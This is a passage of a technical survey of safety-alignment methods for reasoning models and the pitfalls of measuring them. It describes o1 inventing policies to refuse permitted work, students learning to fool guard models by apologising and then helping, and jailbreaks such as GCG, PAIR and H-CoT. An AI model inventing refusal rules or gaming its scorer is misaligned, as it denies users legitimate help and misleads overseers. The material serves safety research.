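GCG disrupts the trace-then-answer format more. It uses the model's weights to find text that triggers a harmful response, and Kim and colleagues aimed it at the point where the trace begins. Under this attack, only 68.7% of TARS's responses had a finished trace, compared with 91.9% of the fine-tuned model's. Among responses with a finished trace, TARS was still safer, at 92.8% against 82.7%. However, the researchers scored only the text after the trace. Some responses had a harmful answer in place of the trace and a safe answer after it, so a user who could read the trace would see both.

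### RL on STAR-1's prompts

In December 2025, *Beyond SFT* found that STAR-1's traces help some models far more than others, and tested RL as an alternative. It kept STAR-1's prompts but let each student write its own responses. Skywork-Reward-V2, a general preference reward model, scored them. The training used REINFORCE++, which is related to GRPO but compares each response with a whole batch rather than only with other responses to the same prompt. A penalty kept the student close to its starting point.

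The table compares RL to fine-tuning on STAR-1. The two safety tests, AttaQ and AIR-Bench, are scored from 0 to 1, and the other scores are percentages.

| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 | 31.9 |
| RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 | 32.1 |
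| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 | 40.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 | 42.6 |
| RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 44.1 |

RL did better on both safety tests, slightly on AttaQ and by a larger margin on AIR-Bench. It also kept or improved most reasoning scores, though Qwen3-8B lost about a point on GPQA. The third model, IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, became safer with RL than with fine-tuning in most categories of harm. Preference training on another dataset made Qwen3-8B nearly as safe as RL did, but lowered its GPQA score by six points.

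STAR-1's 1,000 prompts are all harmful, the condition that made early versions of TARS collapse. The mathematics scores show that these models still answer ordinary problems. Skywork-Reward-V2 scores general quality, so a blank or evasive response probably scores worse than a considered refusal, and the penalty for drifting also helps prevent collapse. But the researchers didn't test borderline prompts, and AIR-Bench counts refusals as safe, so some of the gain could come from over-refusal.

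They also studied how certain the models were at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction in a trace. The measure is entropy,

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even choice among eight has 3 bits. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had all three versions of the 7B model read the same passages, written by the original model.

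| Version | Harmful requests (AttaQ) | Mathematics (AIME 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.24 | 3.12 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.12 | 2.73 |
| RL | 0.09 | 3.00 |

The RL-trained model had the lowest entropy on harmful requests, meaning it was the least uncertain about how to continue. On mathematics, its entropy stayed closer to the original model's, while fine-tuning lowered it. The researchers conclude that RL suppresses unsafe exploration and preserves useful exploration, and they link fine-tuning's lower entropy to weaker reasoning. The link to weaker reasoning fits their results poorly, because the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on AIME 2024. The entropy gap between RL and fine-tuning on harmful requests is also only 0.03 bits.

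### When all the sampled responses are equally bad

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it learns nothing from a group of identical scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, show how often this can happen in safety training. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is

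1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

With eight responses, that chance is 99% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.05 and 8% for p = 0.01. The model therefore gets the least guidance from the prompts on which it most needs correction. In a trial run with a simple safe-or-unsafe reward, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. A graded reward like TARS's would still give different scores to responses in such a group, but it could favor a response just for being less harmful than the rest.

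Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe responses to difficult prompts became more varied during training. They attribute this to the entropy bonus, a common addition to GRPO that rewards variety to encourage exploration. Without a safety signal, the bonus spreads probability over more kinds of unsafe response. But they gave the bonus a weight of 1.0, while a later project by two of TARS's researchers mostly used 0.001, so the problem may be milder elsewhere.

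Their method, Beacon, uses the prompts and safe responses that Lee and colleagues released with ThinkSafe. For harmful prompts, it adds ordinary fine-tuning on a safe response to the RL objective, so the model has an example to imitate even when all its own attempts fail. For harmless prompts, the reward is either the safety score or the average of safety, helpfulness and honesty, whichever is lower, so a perfectly safe but useless refusal scores badly. A penalty also keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but only on harmless prompts.

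In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that got a harmful response and the second is the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Student | Before | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0 / 0.8 | 35.2 / 6.8 | 7.5 / 2.8 | 34.5 / 0.8 | 2.4 / 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4 / 0.4 | 29.3 / 6.8 | 7.4 / 1.2 | 30.1 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 1.2 |
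| R1-distilled 7B | 53.2 / 1.2 | 48.8 / 2.4 | 35.4 / 0.4 | 36.5 / 6.4 | 16.8 / 0.4 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 49.7 / 0.4 | 17.6 / 12.0 | 21.2 / 1.6 | 12.4 / 25.6 | 3.1 / 0.4 |

Plain GRPO was unreliable. It made the R1-distilled 8B model much safer, but the model then refused a quarter of harmless prompts and lost over four points on the reasoning tests. On Qwen3-4B, it raised the rate of harmful responses to StrongREJECT from 8.3% to 32.0%. ThinkSafe, which uses no RL, gave far better results for both Qwen3 models. At 0.6B, Lee and colleagues found that ThinkSafe produced a safer model than GRPO, with similar reasoning scores, in about a seventh of the time, including data generation.

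Beacon did best on WildJailbreak with all four students. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of it on Qwen3-8B, they found that harmless prompts needed separate treatment. The model refused 14.4% of harmless XSTest prompts with neither the special reward nor the penalty, 7% to 8% with only one of them, and 1.2% with both.

*CHASE* (2026) combines RL and fine-tuning in a different order, with RL first. RL with GRPO produces occasional refusals of adversarial prompts but can't make them consistent. *CHASE* then collects the best refusals and fine-tunes the model on them, with one harmless example for every harmful one.

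### Rewarding the trace

TARS's safety reward depends only on the answer, so a model that reasons towards helping with a crime loses no reward if it refuses at the end. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SARA, a method with public code. SARA trains on 1,000 harmful prompts from SafeChain and 1,000 harmless ones from *FalseReject*. In half of the training examples, the trace already has a misleading opening that the student has to recover from.

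For a harmful prompt, the reward is

r = ½ × c × e + ½ × a,

where a guard model scores the safety of the trace (c) and the answer (a) from 0 to 1. The term e measures how early the trace recognises the harm. A judge model looks for the first sentence that identifies the harm and also turns towards refusing or redirecting. If k sentences come before it in a trace of N sentences, then e = 1 − k/N, and e is 0 if no such sentence appears.

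Suppose safety first comes up in the third sentence of a ten-sentence trace, with c = 0.9 and a = 1. Then e = 0.8 and the reward is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86. If the trace never identified the harm, the same safe answer would earn 0.5. For harmless prompts, another judge scores the extent of refusal in the answer, and less refusal earns a higher reward.

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the reward on an 8B Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had distilled from a later version of R1. The table shows the share of traces that recognised the harm and the share of answers that were safe. In the attack, someone supplies a harmful opening for the trace.

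| Reward | Under attack: trace | Under attack: answer | No such attack: trace | No such attack: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.8% | 99.4% | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| Safety of the trace only | 64.2% | 99.4% | 65.4% | 97.4% |
| Early recognition only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 71.4% | 87.4% |
| Full SARA reward | 75.1% | 97.4% | 72.8% | 95.4% |

Rewarding only the answer produced the safest answers, but in many traces the model never recognised the harm. SARA improved the traces under attack but made the answers slightly less safe, and it made little difference to the traces otherwise. The judge that measured recognition in this test had also supplied part of the training reward, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly. After training, only 52% of the model's answers were safe against H-CoT, a jailbreak that targets safety reasoning, up from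 16% before.

Two of TARS's researchers took the opposite approach in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, which argues that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" on a decision the model has already made. Its method, SEAR, rewards the reasoning trace for exploring harmful ideas and the answer for being safe. In one example, the trace works through a blackmail plan before the model notes that this is illegal and refuses. The idea is that examining the dangerous reading of a request helps the model judge whether the danger is real.

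The two rewards have to apply to separate parts of the response. When the researchers applied the sum of the two to the whole response, the traces kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the answers also became less helpful. Training was stable when they separated the rewards and capped the reward for harm in the trace.

SEAR's 1.5B model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer borderline prompts. A model trained with a TARS-style reward on the answer scored 0.892, and a 7B version of TARS scored 0.909. The measure is a quadratic mean, √((a² + b²)/2). A model that refused everything would score 0.71, so the gaps are modest. SEAR would be a poor choice for any product that shows users the trace, since it trains the model to write harmful material there.

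### What the rewards can miss

RL optimises for the scorer's ratings, even when they are wrong. Kim and colleagues list harassment, hate, violence and sexual content as example categories for TARS's moderation classifier. A polite phishing message might get a low rating in all of them, and TARS would then reward it as much as a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that refusal wording can lead some guard models to label a response safe, so a student could learn to apologise and then help anyway.

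Using different scorers for training and testing catches some cases where a model has learned to exploit the training scorer's biases. Chen and colleagues trained with a reward model and tested with Llama Guard, then repeated the evaluation of Qwen3-8B with GPT-6 and human annotators, with similar results. *Beyond SFT* has a weaker check on AttaQ, because it uses preference reward models both for training and for scoring that benchmark, and the two models may share biases.

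These experiments also cover only small student models. TARS's main tests used a 1.5B model, and the largest models were 8B in *Beyond SFT* and 14B in Beacon and SARA. *Beyond SFT* notes that models of 70B or more may respond differently to RL, and that it ran no targeted attacks on its trained models.

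## How safety results are measured and why they are hard to compare

A model's published safety rate depends partly on the researchers' choice of prompts, sampling method, judge, and threshold for counting a response as unsafe. These choices vary so much that the same untrained model can score 25 points higher in one paper than in another.

Suppose a user asks for a text message that would trick an elderly man into revealing his banking password. The model refuses, but its reasoning trace mentions two ploys that tend to work on older people. A program that searches for refusal phrases would label the response safe, and so would a guard model that reads only the answer. A guard model that also reads the trace might label it unsafe. In Jiang and colleagues' StrongREJECT test of DeepSeek's models, more than a fifth of responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer.

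Results also depend on whether researchers average harm ratings or count the responses above a cut-off. StrongREJECT's own scoring method rates each response from 0 to 1. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues averaged these ratings for RealSafe-R1, so ten responses each rated 0.4 would give a harm score of 0.4. A researcher who counts only ratings above 0.5 as harmful would report 0% for the same responses.

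Safety scores also depend on how researchers count repeated attempts. When the full DeepSeek-R1 was given 60 StrongREJECT requests five times each, 93.7% of all its responses were safe. Most of its responses were safe for 98.3% of the requests, but all five were safe for only 78.3%. The last figure matters most if users can keep trying.

### The same model in different papers

The table gives the share of safe responses to StrongREJECT that three papers report for R1-distilled models before any safety training.

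| R1-distilled model | SafeChain paper | STAR-1 paper | SInternal paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 36.4% | 36.1% | 49.8% |
| 8B | 46.6% | 59.1% | 55.3% |
| 14B | 42.8% | 68.4% | 58.8% |
| 32B | 50.5% | 74.1% | – |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, who developed SInternal, scored only the final answers, which could explain their higher figure for the 7B model. The gap between the first two columns is harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard and had the models always choose the most likely next token, as did Wang, Tu and colleagues. The two groups may have used different versions of Llama Guard or different limits on response length, but it isn't obvious why that would affect the larger models and not the 7B one. On WildJailbreak, the two groups' figures for the same models are within about five points of each other.

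Scores also vary when different groups train the same model on the same data. SafeChain's 7B student gave safe responses to 53.4% of StrongREJECT requests in its own paper. When Wang, Tu and colleagues trained the same model on the same 40,000 examples, it scored 64.9%, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues' version scored 51.1%. Compared with the score each paper reported for the model before this training, the gains were 17, 29 and 1 points, respectively. The training settings probably differed. The SafeChain paper's settings give about 10,000 updates, several times as many as STAR-1's would on the same data.

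SafeChain's published result of 53.4% is about 46 points below STAR-1's published 99.0%. The gap is 34 points in the STAR-1 paper, where one group trained and tested both models.

### How accurate the judges are

To choose a judge for SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues collected 360 responses from six reasoning models and dropped 88 that they couldn't confidently label safe or unsafe. On the remaining 272, Llama Guard agreed with the human label 88.2% of the time, HarmBench's classifier 80.9%, OpenAI's moderation service 80.5% and a search for refusal phrases 70.2%. These judges are probably less accurate on jailbreaks, because the test used only plainly harmful requests and excluded the unclear responses.

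Even a fairly accurate judge distorts a comparison. Let s be the true share of safe responses, a the share of safe responses that the judge labels correctly, and b the share of unsafe responses that it labels correctly. The measured safety rate is

s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − b).

If a and b are both 0.88, a model that is safe 90% of the time scores 80% and one that is safe 50% of the time scores 50%, so a true gap of 40 points appears as 30.

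The bigger problem is that a and b can change from one model to another. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Safety training changes style considerably. For example, the improved Tsinghua instruction makes every refusal begin with "Sorry". If an apology makes the judge more lenient, part of the measured safety gain comes from the judge's errors.

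Attacks make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for responses to attacks on four open models and used them to check four judges, including Llama Guard 3. The judges' average accuracy was below 60% on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would give 50%. However, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded obvious refusals, which judges rarely get wrong, so the result applies to difficult cases rather than a whole benchmark. People judged only 1,437 of the flagged responses to be harmful, which suggests that some published attack success rates are far too high.

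Using one guard model for several jobs can also hide its mistakes. Suppose 30% of a teacher's responses are unsafe, and the guard misses a tenth of those but passes every safe response. About 4% of the filtered training set is then unsafe. A student trained on this set may learn to produce similar responses, and the same guard will pass them in the test. If the guard also supplies the reward in RL, training finds and reinforces such responses.

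Llama Guard both filtered SafeChain's data and scored the models trained on it, which could bias the scores in their favor. The bias can't have helped much, since the models still scored poorly, but it is a greater concern when a model scores close to 100%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by using Qwen's guard model for the RL reward and Llama Guard for the test.

### Sampling and the 30-question test

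At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score z, and the sampling settings determine how it chooses between them. With temperature T, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of T = 1, the model picks the more likely one 69% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 it always picks the more likely one, which is called greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues found that their models became less safe as the temperature rose.

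The effect on reasoning scores is clearest on AIME 2024. The table shows five results for the R1-distilled 8B model and, where the paper reports it, the model's score after training on SafeChain.

| Paper | How it scored AIME | Before | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | Greedy, one attempt | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| STAR-1 | Greedy, one attempt | 33.3% | – |
| Tsinghua study | Average of four runs | 39.2% | – |
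| RealSafe-R1 | Random sampling, average of several runs | 50.6% | 40.5% |
| SInternal | Solved at least once in 16 attempts | 83.3% | 66.7% |

Training on SafeChain appears to raise the model's math score by 27 points in one paper and to lower it by 10 and 17 points in two others. The safety examples are unlikely to have taught the model to solve eight more competition problems. More likely, the 16.7% it scored before training came from an unusually bad single run.

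The first two papers got 5 and 10 correct answers from the same model, although greedy decoding should give the same result every time. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) found that scores at temperature 0 were steadier but not fully repeatable. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the hardware could move the 7B model's AIME score by 6 points, and that limiting the length of the output lowered scores.

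SInternal measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in 16 attempts. This score is stable but obscures losses in ability. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16. If safety training cut the chance of solving a problem from 50% to 25% per attempt, the 16-attempt score would fall only from nearly 100% to 99%.

With 30 questions, each answer is worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is

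√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091,

or about 9 points. This treats the questions as a random sample of possible ones. When a model repeats the same 30, its scores vary less, because it nearly always solves some and nearly always misses others. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points for the 7B model over ten runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the 1.5B model's scores ranged from 18.3% to 36.7% depending on the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices.

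Averaging over k runs divides the run-to-run variation by √k. With four runs, the variation falls from 6.3 points to about 3.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 4.5. A change in AIME of less than about 9 points could easily be due to chance. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs, which lowers that threshold to between 5 and 6 points.

STAR-1's average loss of 1.1 points in reasoning is well within this noise. Wang, Tu and colleagues gave AIME's 30 questions the same weight as the 12,102 in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. About 0.7 of the 1.1 points comes from AIME, where the five models together gave five fewer correct answers in 150 attempts. But MATH-500 scores for the 7B model varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so chance can't explain the fall from 91.6% to 48.8% that DirectRefusal caused in a 32B model.

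### Training and testing on the same sources

SafeChain's training prompts and one of its two safety tests come from WildJailbreak. Jiang and colleagues picked the 250 test prompts at random and don't describe checking the training set for near-copies of them. STAR-1 also uses WildJailbreak as both a source and a test. Its other three tests, StrongREJECT, WildChat and JBB-Behaviors, aren't among its 18 sources.

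Wang, Tu and colleagues removed near-copies of the test questions, but this leaves prompts that disguise a different request in the same way. It also can't prevent overlap with tests that other groups choose later. STAR-1's sources include 1,400 prompts from AttaQ, which *Beyond SFT* used to measure how well STAR-1 works. Two other sources draw on AdvBench, which supplied the Tsinghua test questions. STAR-1's final 1,000 prompts may include few or none of the prompts from AttaQ and AdvBench.

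Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested on Fortress, a separate jailbreak benchmark, which gives some idea of how much the overlap matters. STAR-1 lowered the 7B student's rate of unsafe answers by 26 points on WildJailbreak but only 6 on Fortress. With SafeChain, the rate fell by 12 points on WildJailbreak and rose by 8 on Fortress. At 8B and 14B, however, neither dataset had a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, so the overlap doesn't consistently inflate the results. The Tsinghua study has a similar problem with over-refusal, since it trained on some XSTest prompts and tested on others.

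### Fixed and adaptive attacks

WildJailbreak gives every model the same fixed prompts, which makes comparison easy, but a model can do well by learning the disguises those prompts use. PAIR instead adapts its prompts to the model being tested. Zhang, Loye and colleagues got unsafe responses from the untrained Qwen3-14B to 2 of their 50 test questions when they asked them plainly, and to 46 when they used PAIR.

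Fifty questions are enough to show a gap of that size but not to rank methods with similar success rates. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 7 percentage points. Even if no attack succeeds in 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

Adaptive attacks are also harder to reproduce. The result depends on the model that rewrites the requests, the number of attempts and the judge that decides whether an attack has worked. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses as harmful, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many small variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

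No single attack fully measures a model's safety. The 14B student model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained on STAR-1 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of plain StrongREJECT requests, 18.4% of WildJailbreak prompts, 28.2% of Fortress prompts and 100% of prompts using the H-CoT jailbreak.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would train the same student models on each dataset and choose the learning rate and number of updates separately for each, since settings that suit 1,000 examples may not suit 40,000. The test prompts would come from sources that none of the datasets used. Each model would answer each prompt several times, with at least ten runs on AIME. Two unrelated judges would score the traces and answers separately, and people would check a sample from every trained model. At least one attack would adapt to the model it targets and get the same number of attempts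 against each. The tests would also include borderline prompts to measure how much of the safety came from refusing too often.

Many of the existing side-by-side tests, including the one by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, come from groups with a competing method. Theirs is still useful because it compares SafeChain and STAR-1 using the same tests on the same three student models, then repeats the tests after identical RL training. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers from the 14B student.

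| Training before RL | WildJailbreak | Fortress | WildJailbreak after RL | Fortress after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 52.6 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| SafeChain | 45.2 | 48.2 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| STAR-1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 3.6 | 7.8 |

STAR-1's large lead over SafeChain disappears after RL, except on WildJailbreak for the 7B and 8B students, where it shrinks from 14 and 24 points to between 7 and 8. A ranking of datasets based on fine-tuning alone may therefore be a poor guide for a developer who plans to use RL afterwards.

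## How close open recipes come to frontier-lab results

Researchers outside OpenAI have built some version of every step in deliberative alignment, though rarely all in one project, and a few of their small models now do well on public safety tests. It is hard to tell whether those models are as robust as OpenAI's, because OpenAI described its method but did not release its training data or its most difficult tests. In the fullest open run of the pipeline, at the University of Maryland, some student models became much safer and others became less safe than before training.

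### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on StrongREJECT, with jailbreaks added, and on XSTest's harmless prompts. It reported a Pareto improvement, meaning o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

The StrongREJECT score, goodness@0.1, is stricter than the averages in most open papers. For each request, it counts only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best. If two of 20 techniques always get a harmful answer and the other 18 never do, the average safety rate is 90%, but goodness@0.1 is zero. A 90% average in an open paper is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a 90% goodness@0.1 for o1 would be.

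In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) gives exact figures for several other tests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe responses | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92.0% |
| Toxic WildChat conversations: safe responses | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts: answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Harmful requests with images: safe responses | 99% | – | 96% |
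| Harmless requests with images: answered | 48% | – | 96% |

The largest safety gain is on the difficult requests, which OpenAI created itself. On XSTest, o1 beats GPT-4o by only 1.6 points, or four prompts out of 250, and the earlier o1-preview scores higher than both. With images, o1 answers twice as many harmless requests but is slightly less safe.

GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than their safety training, so OpenAI's ablations are better evidence for the method. According to its paper, models that received safety data only in fine-tuning or only in RL scored between a model with no safety data and a model that received it in both stages. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to situations outside the safety data, including other languages and encoded requests.

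The jailbreak results may overstate o1's robustness. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on LessWrong, points out that people had designed the jailbreaks to work against models without this training, and predicts that new ones will target o1's reasoning. The H-CoT jailbreak described earlier, which hijacks a model's safety reasoning, fits that prediction.

Training a model to recall rules can also lead it to recall rules that don't exist. OpenAI had GPT-4o check 102,443 of o1's responses for signs of deception, and GPT-4o flagged 180. In 91 of these, o1 had invented a policy and withheld information to follow it. For example, it refused to write a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would be a form of cheating. The rate is tiny, but the prompts were synthetic, and the monitor may have missed other invented rules because it looked only for deception. The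 open projects discussed so far don't report how often their student models invent rules.

### The recipe, part by part

The table sets OpenAI's recipe beside the closest open work.

| Part | OpenAI | Closest open version | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Internal policies, matched to each prompt's category | STAR-1's eight published policies | STAR-1's are short, with three rules each |
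| Prompts | Sorted by safety category, not released | STAR-1's 40,961 harmful prompts | Few unclear requests or long conversations |
| Teacher | The model being trained, before it has any safety data | STAR-S and ThinkSafe, where the student writes its own traces | Most other projects use a different model as teacher |
| Judge | A model that reads the specification | GPT-4o with STAR-1's policies | Used to filter data, not as a reward in RL |
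| Fine-tuning | On traces with the specification removed | STAR-1 and STAR-S | Small |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards from the same policy-aware judge | TARS, Beacon and SARA | Rewards come mostly from guards and general reward models |
| Scale | o1, o3 and later models; amount of safety data unpublished | Students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | No matched test on a frontier model |

Open projects have copied fine-tuning most closely. However, *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) criticizes the usual approach for giving the wording of a rule the same weight in training as the analysis that follows it. A student model might therefore learn to recite rules well without getting much better at applying them.

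The specification matters most for requests that a short rule doesn't settle. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding example cases to the written rules. STAR-1's policies don't include such cases.

The judge is a larger gap between open and frontier-lab recipes. A guard model can classify a response as harmful or harmless, but it can't check the response against a rule it wasn't given. If a policy permits a historical account of a crime but forbids instructions for committing it, a policy-aware judge can reward the account and penalize the instructions. A guard model might label both unsafe, or reward a refusal as much as the permitted answer. Adding a helpfulness reward for harmless prompts, as TARS does, solves only part of this problem, because someone still has to decide in advance which prompts are harmless.

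Scale is the hardest part to reproduce. Most academic tests still use the R1-distilled models from January 2025, which did not go through RL themselves. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that Qwen3-8B, a newer model commonly used as a student, was also trained without the RL stages. OpenAI's o1 learned to reason through large-scale RL, so results from the smaller students give little indication of how much the same data would add to a model like o1.

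OpenAI has also moved on to the safe-completion training described earlier, while most open projects are still trying to reproduce the 2024 version.

### The Maryland study

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, ran both stages with seven teachers and six students. The teachers were QwQ-32B and six R1-distilled models with 1.5B to 70B parameters. The students were Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models with 0.5B to 14B parameters, which had to learn to write reasoning traces as well as to reason about safety.

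The researchers used the roughly 41,000 prompts from which STAR-1's developers picked their final 1,000. They gave each teacher a prompt with the matching policy and filtered the responses with Llama Guard. They then removed the policies, fine-tuned the students on the prompts and filtered responses, and trained them with GRPO, using Llama Guard as the reward model.

Larger teachers gave fewer harmful responses to the training prompts but did not reliably produce safer students. For six of the seven teachers, the table gives the attack success rate on WildJailbreak for three students after fine-tuning. The last column gives the largest student's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

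| R1-distilled teacher | Llama 1B: attacks | Qwen 7B: attacks | Qwen 14B: attacks | Qwen 14B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 18.7 | 24.8 | 35.4 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 44.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 21.4 | 22.4 | 17.8 | 68.4 |
| Llama 8B | 11.0 | 25.0 | 9.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 44.1 | 25.1 | 15.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.6 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 87.1 |
| Llama 70B | 47.3 | 28.6 | 19.3 | 84.1 |

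Every teacher made the 14B student safer, but the 70B teacher made the Llama student far less safe than it had been as an ordinary chat model. The 8B teacher did better than the 70B one with all three students. The differences remained when teacher and student came from the same base model, and also after GRPO.

Weak teachers did more consistent damage to general ability. The 14B student's GSM8K score with the 1.5B teacher was about half its score with the 32B teacher. The size of the damage is uncertain because the tests limited responses to 2,048 tokens and some scores are suspiciously low. One 1.5B student got 12.6% on a selection of MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give about 25%. Some students probably didn't finish their responses or didn't answer in the expected format.

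The results against PAIR are more encouraging. The attack's success rate fell from 68% to 18% for the 7B Qwen student and from 88% to 68% for the Llama student. Learning from the 70B teacher had made the Qwen student slightly less safe on WildJailbreak, so neither test alone is enough to judge the training.

Pathmanathan and Huang used Llama Guard for filtering, rewards and scoring, which carries the risks described earlier. They also didn't test for over-refusal, even though the GRPO stage had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Their study is still the broadest open test of how the choice of teacher affects the result.

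### Choosing the response least like the old model

Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. Many prompts with an unsafe first response got safe responses more than half the time. The trained student models could often refuse but did so unreliably, and the researchers looked for a way to pick out the safe responses without a guard model.

Their idea was to compare the student with the chat model it had been before training. Both models read the same prompt and response, and the researchers take each model's internal activations at the final token. If h_new is the trained student's vector of activations and h_old is the original model's, the similarity is

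sim = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ ‖h_old‖).

A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, so the method returns whichever of eight responses has the lowest.

The table shows the average effect of this and two other ways of choosing, compared with taking a single response. The changes are proportional, so a 30% reduction would lower an attack success rate from 20% to 14%. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts that people shared online.

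| Way of choosing | Attacks: DAN | Attacks: WildJailbreak | Attacks: StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Difference in token probabilities | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Lowest similarity | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |
| Lowest similarity, after GRPO | −21.9% | −35.3% | −48.0% | −5.3% | −9.7% |

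Choosing the response the model was most certain of made results much worse, although the same approach helps in mathematics. The second method uses KL divergence to measure how far the student's token probabilities have moved from the original model's. It improved safety but greatly reduced general ability, probably because most tokens in a response have nothing to do with safety.

The similarity method worked better, but the loss of capability varied between student-teacher pairs. For the 14B student with a 14B teacher, attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 11.8% to 1.5%, while the GSM8K score fell only from 84.3% to 82.2%. For the Llama student with the 1.5B teacher, the GSM8K score fell from 17.2% to 2.9%. The researchers describe the average loss as minimal, which understates a fall of more than a tenth on MMLU. The method also requires eight responses and a second model, and it made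 almost no difference against PAIR.

Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model and persists through both training stages. The correlation is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. The similarity measure might partly detect whether a response is a refusal in the style the student has just learned. If so, choosing the least similar response would also select needless refusals, and the study includes no test for this.

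They found that the method did little for ordinary chat models compared with their base models, and they suggest that the uncertainty is a by-product of teaching a model to reason. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues, makes that less likely, because it found that models trained only to refuse also became much safer when the researchers chose from more samples. Safety seems to be unreliable under both kinds of training, even if this measure detects the problem in only one.

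### What model developers released

GPT-OSS allows a more direct look at OpenAI's method. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that the company trained both models with deliberative alignment and also filtered hazardous material out of their pre-training data, so outsiders can't tell how much each step contributed to the models' safety.

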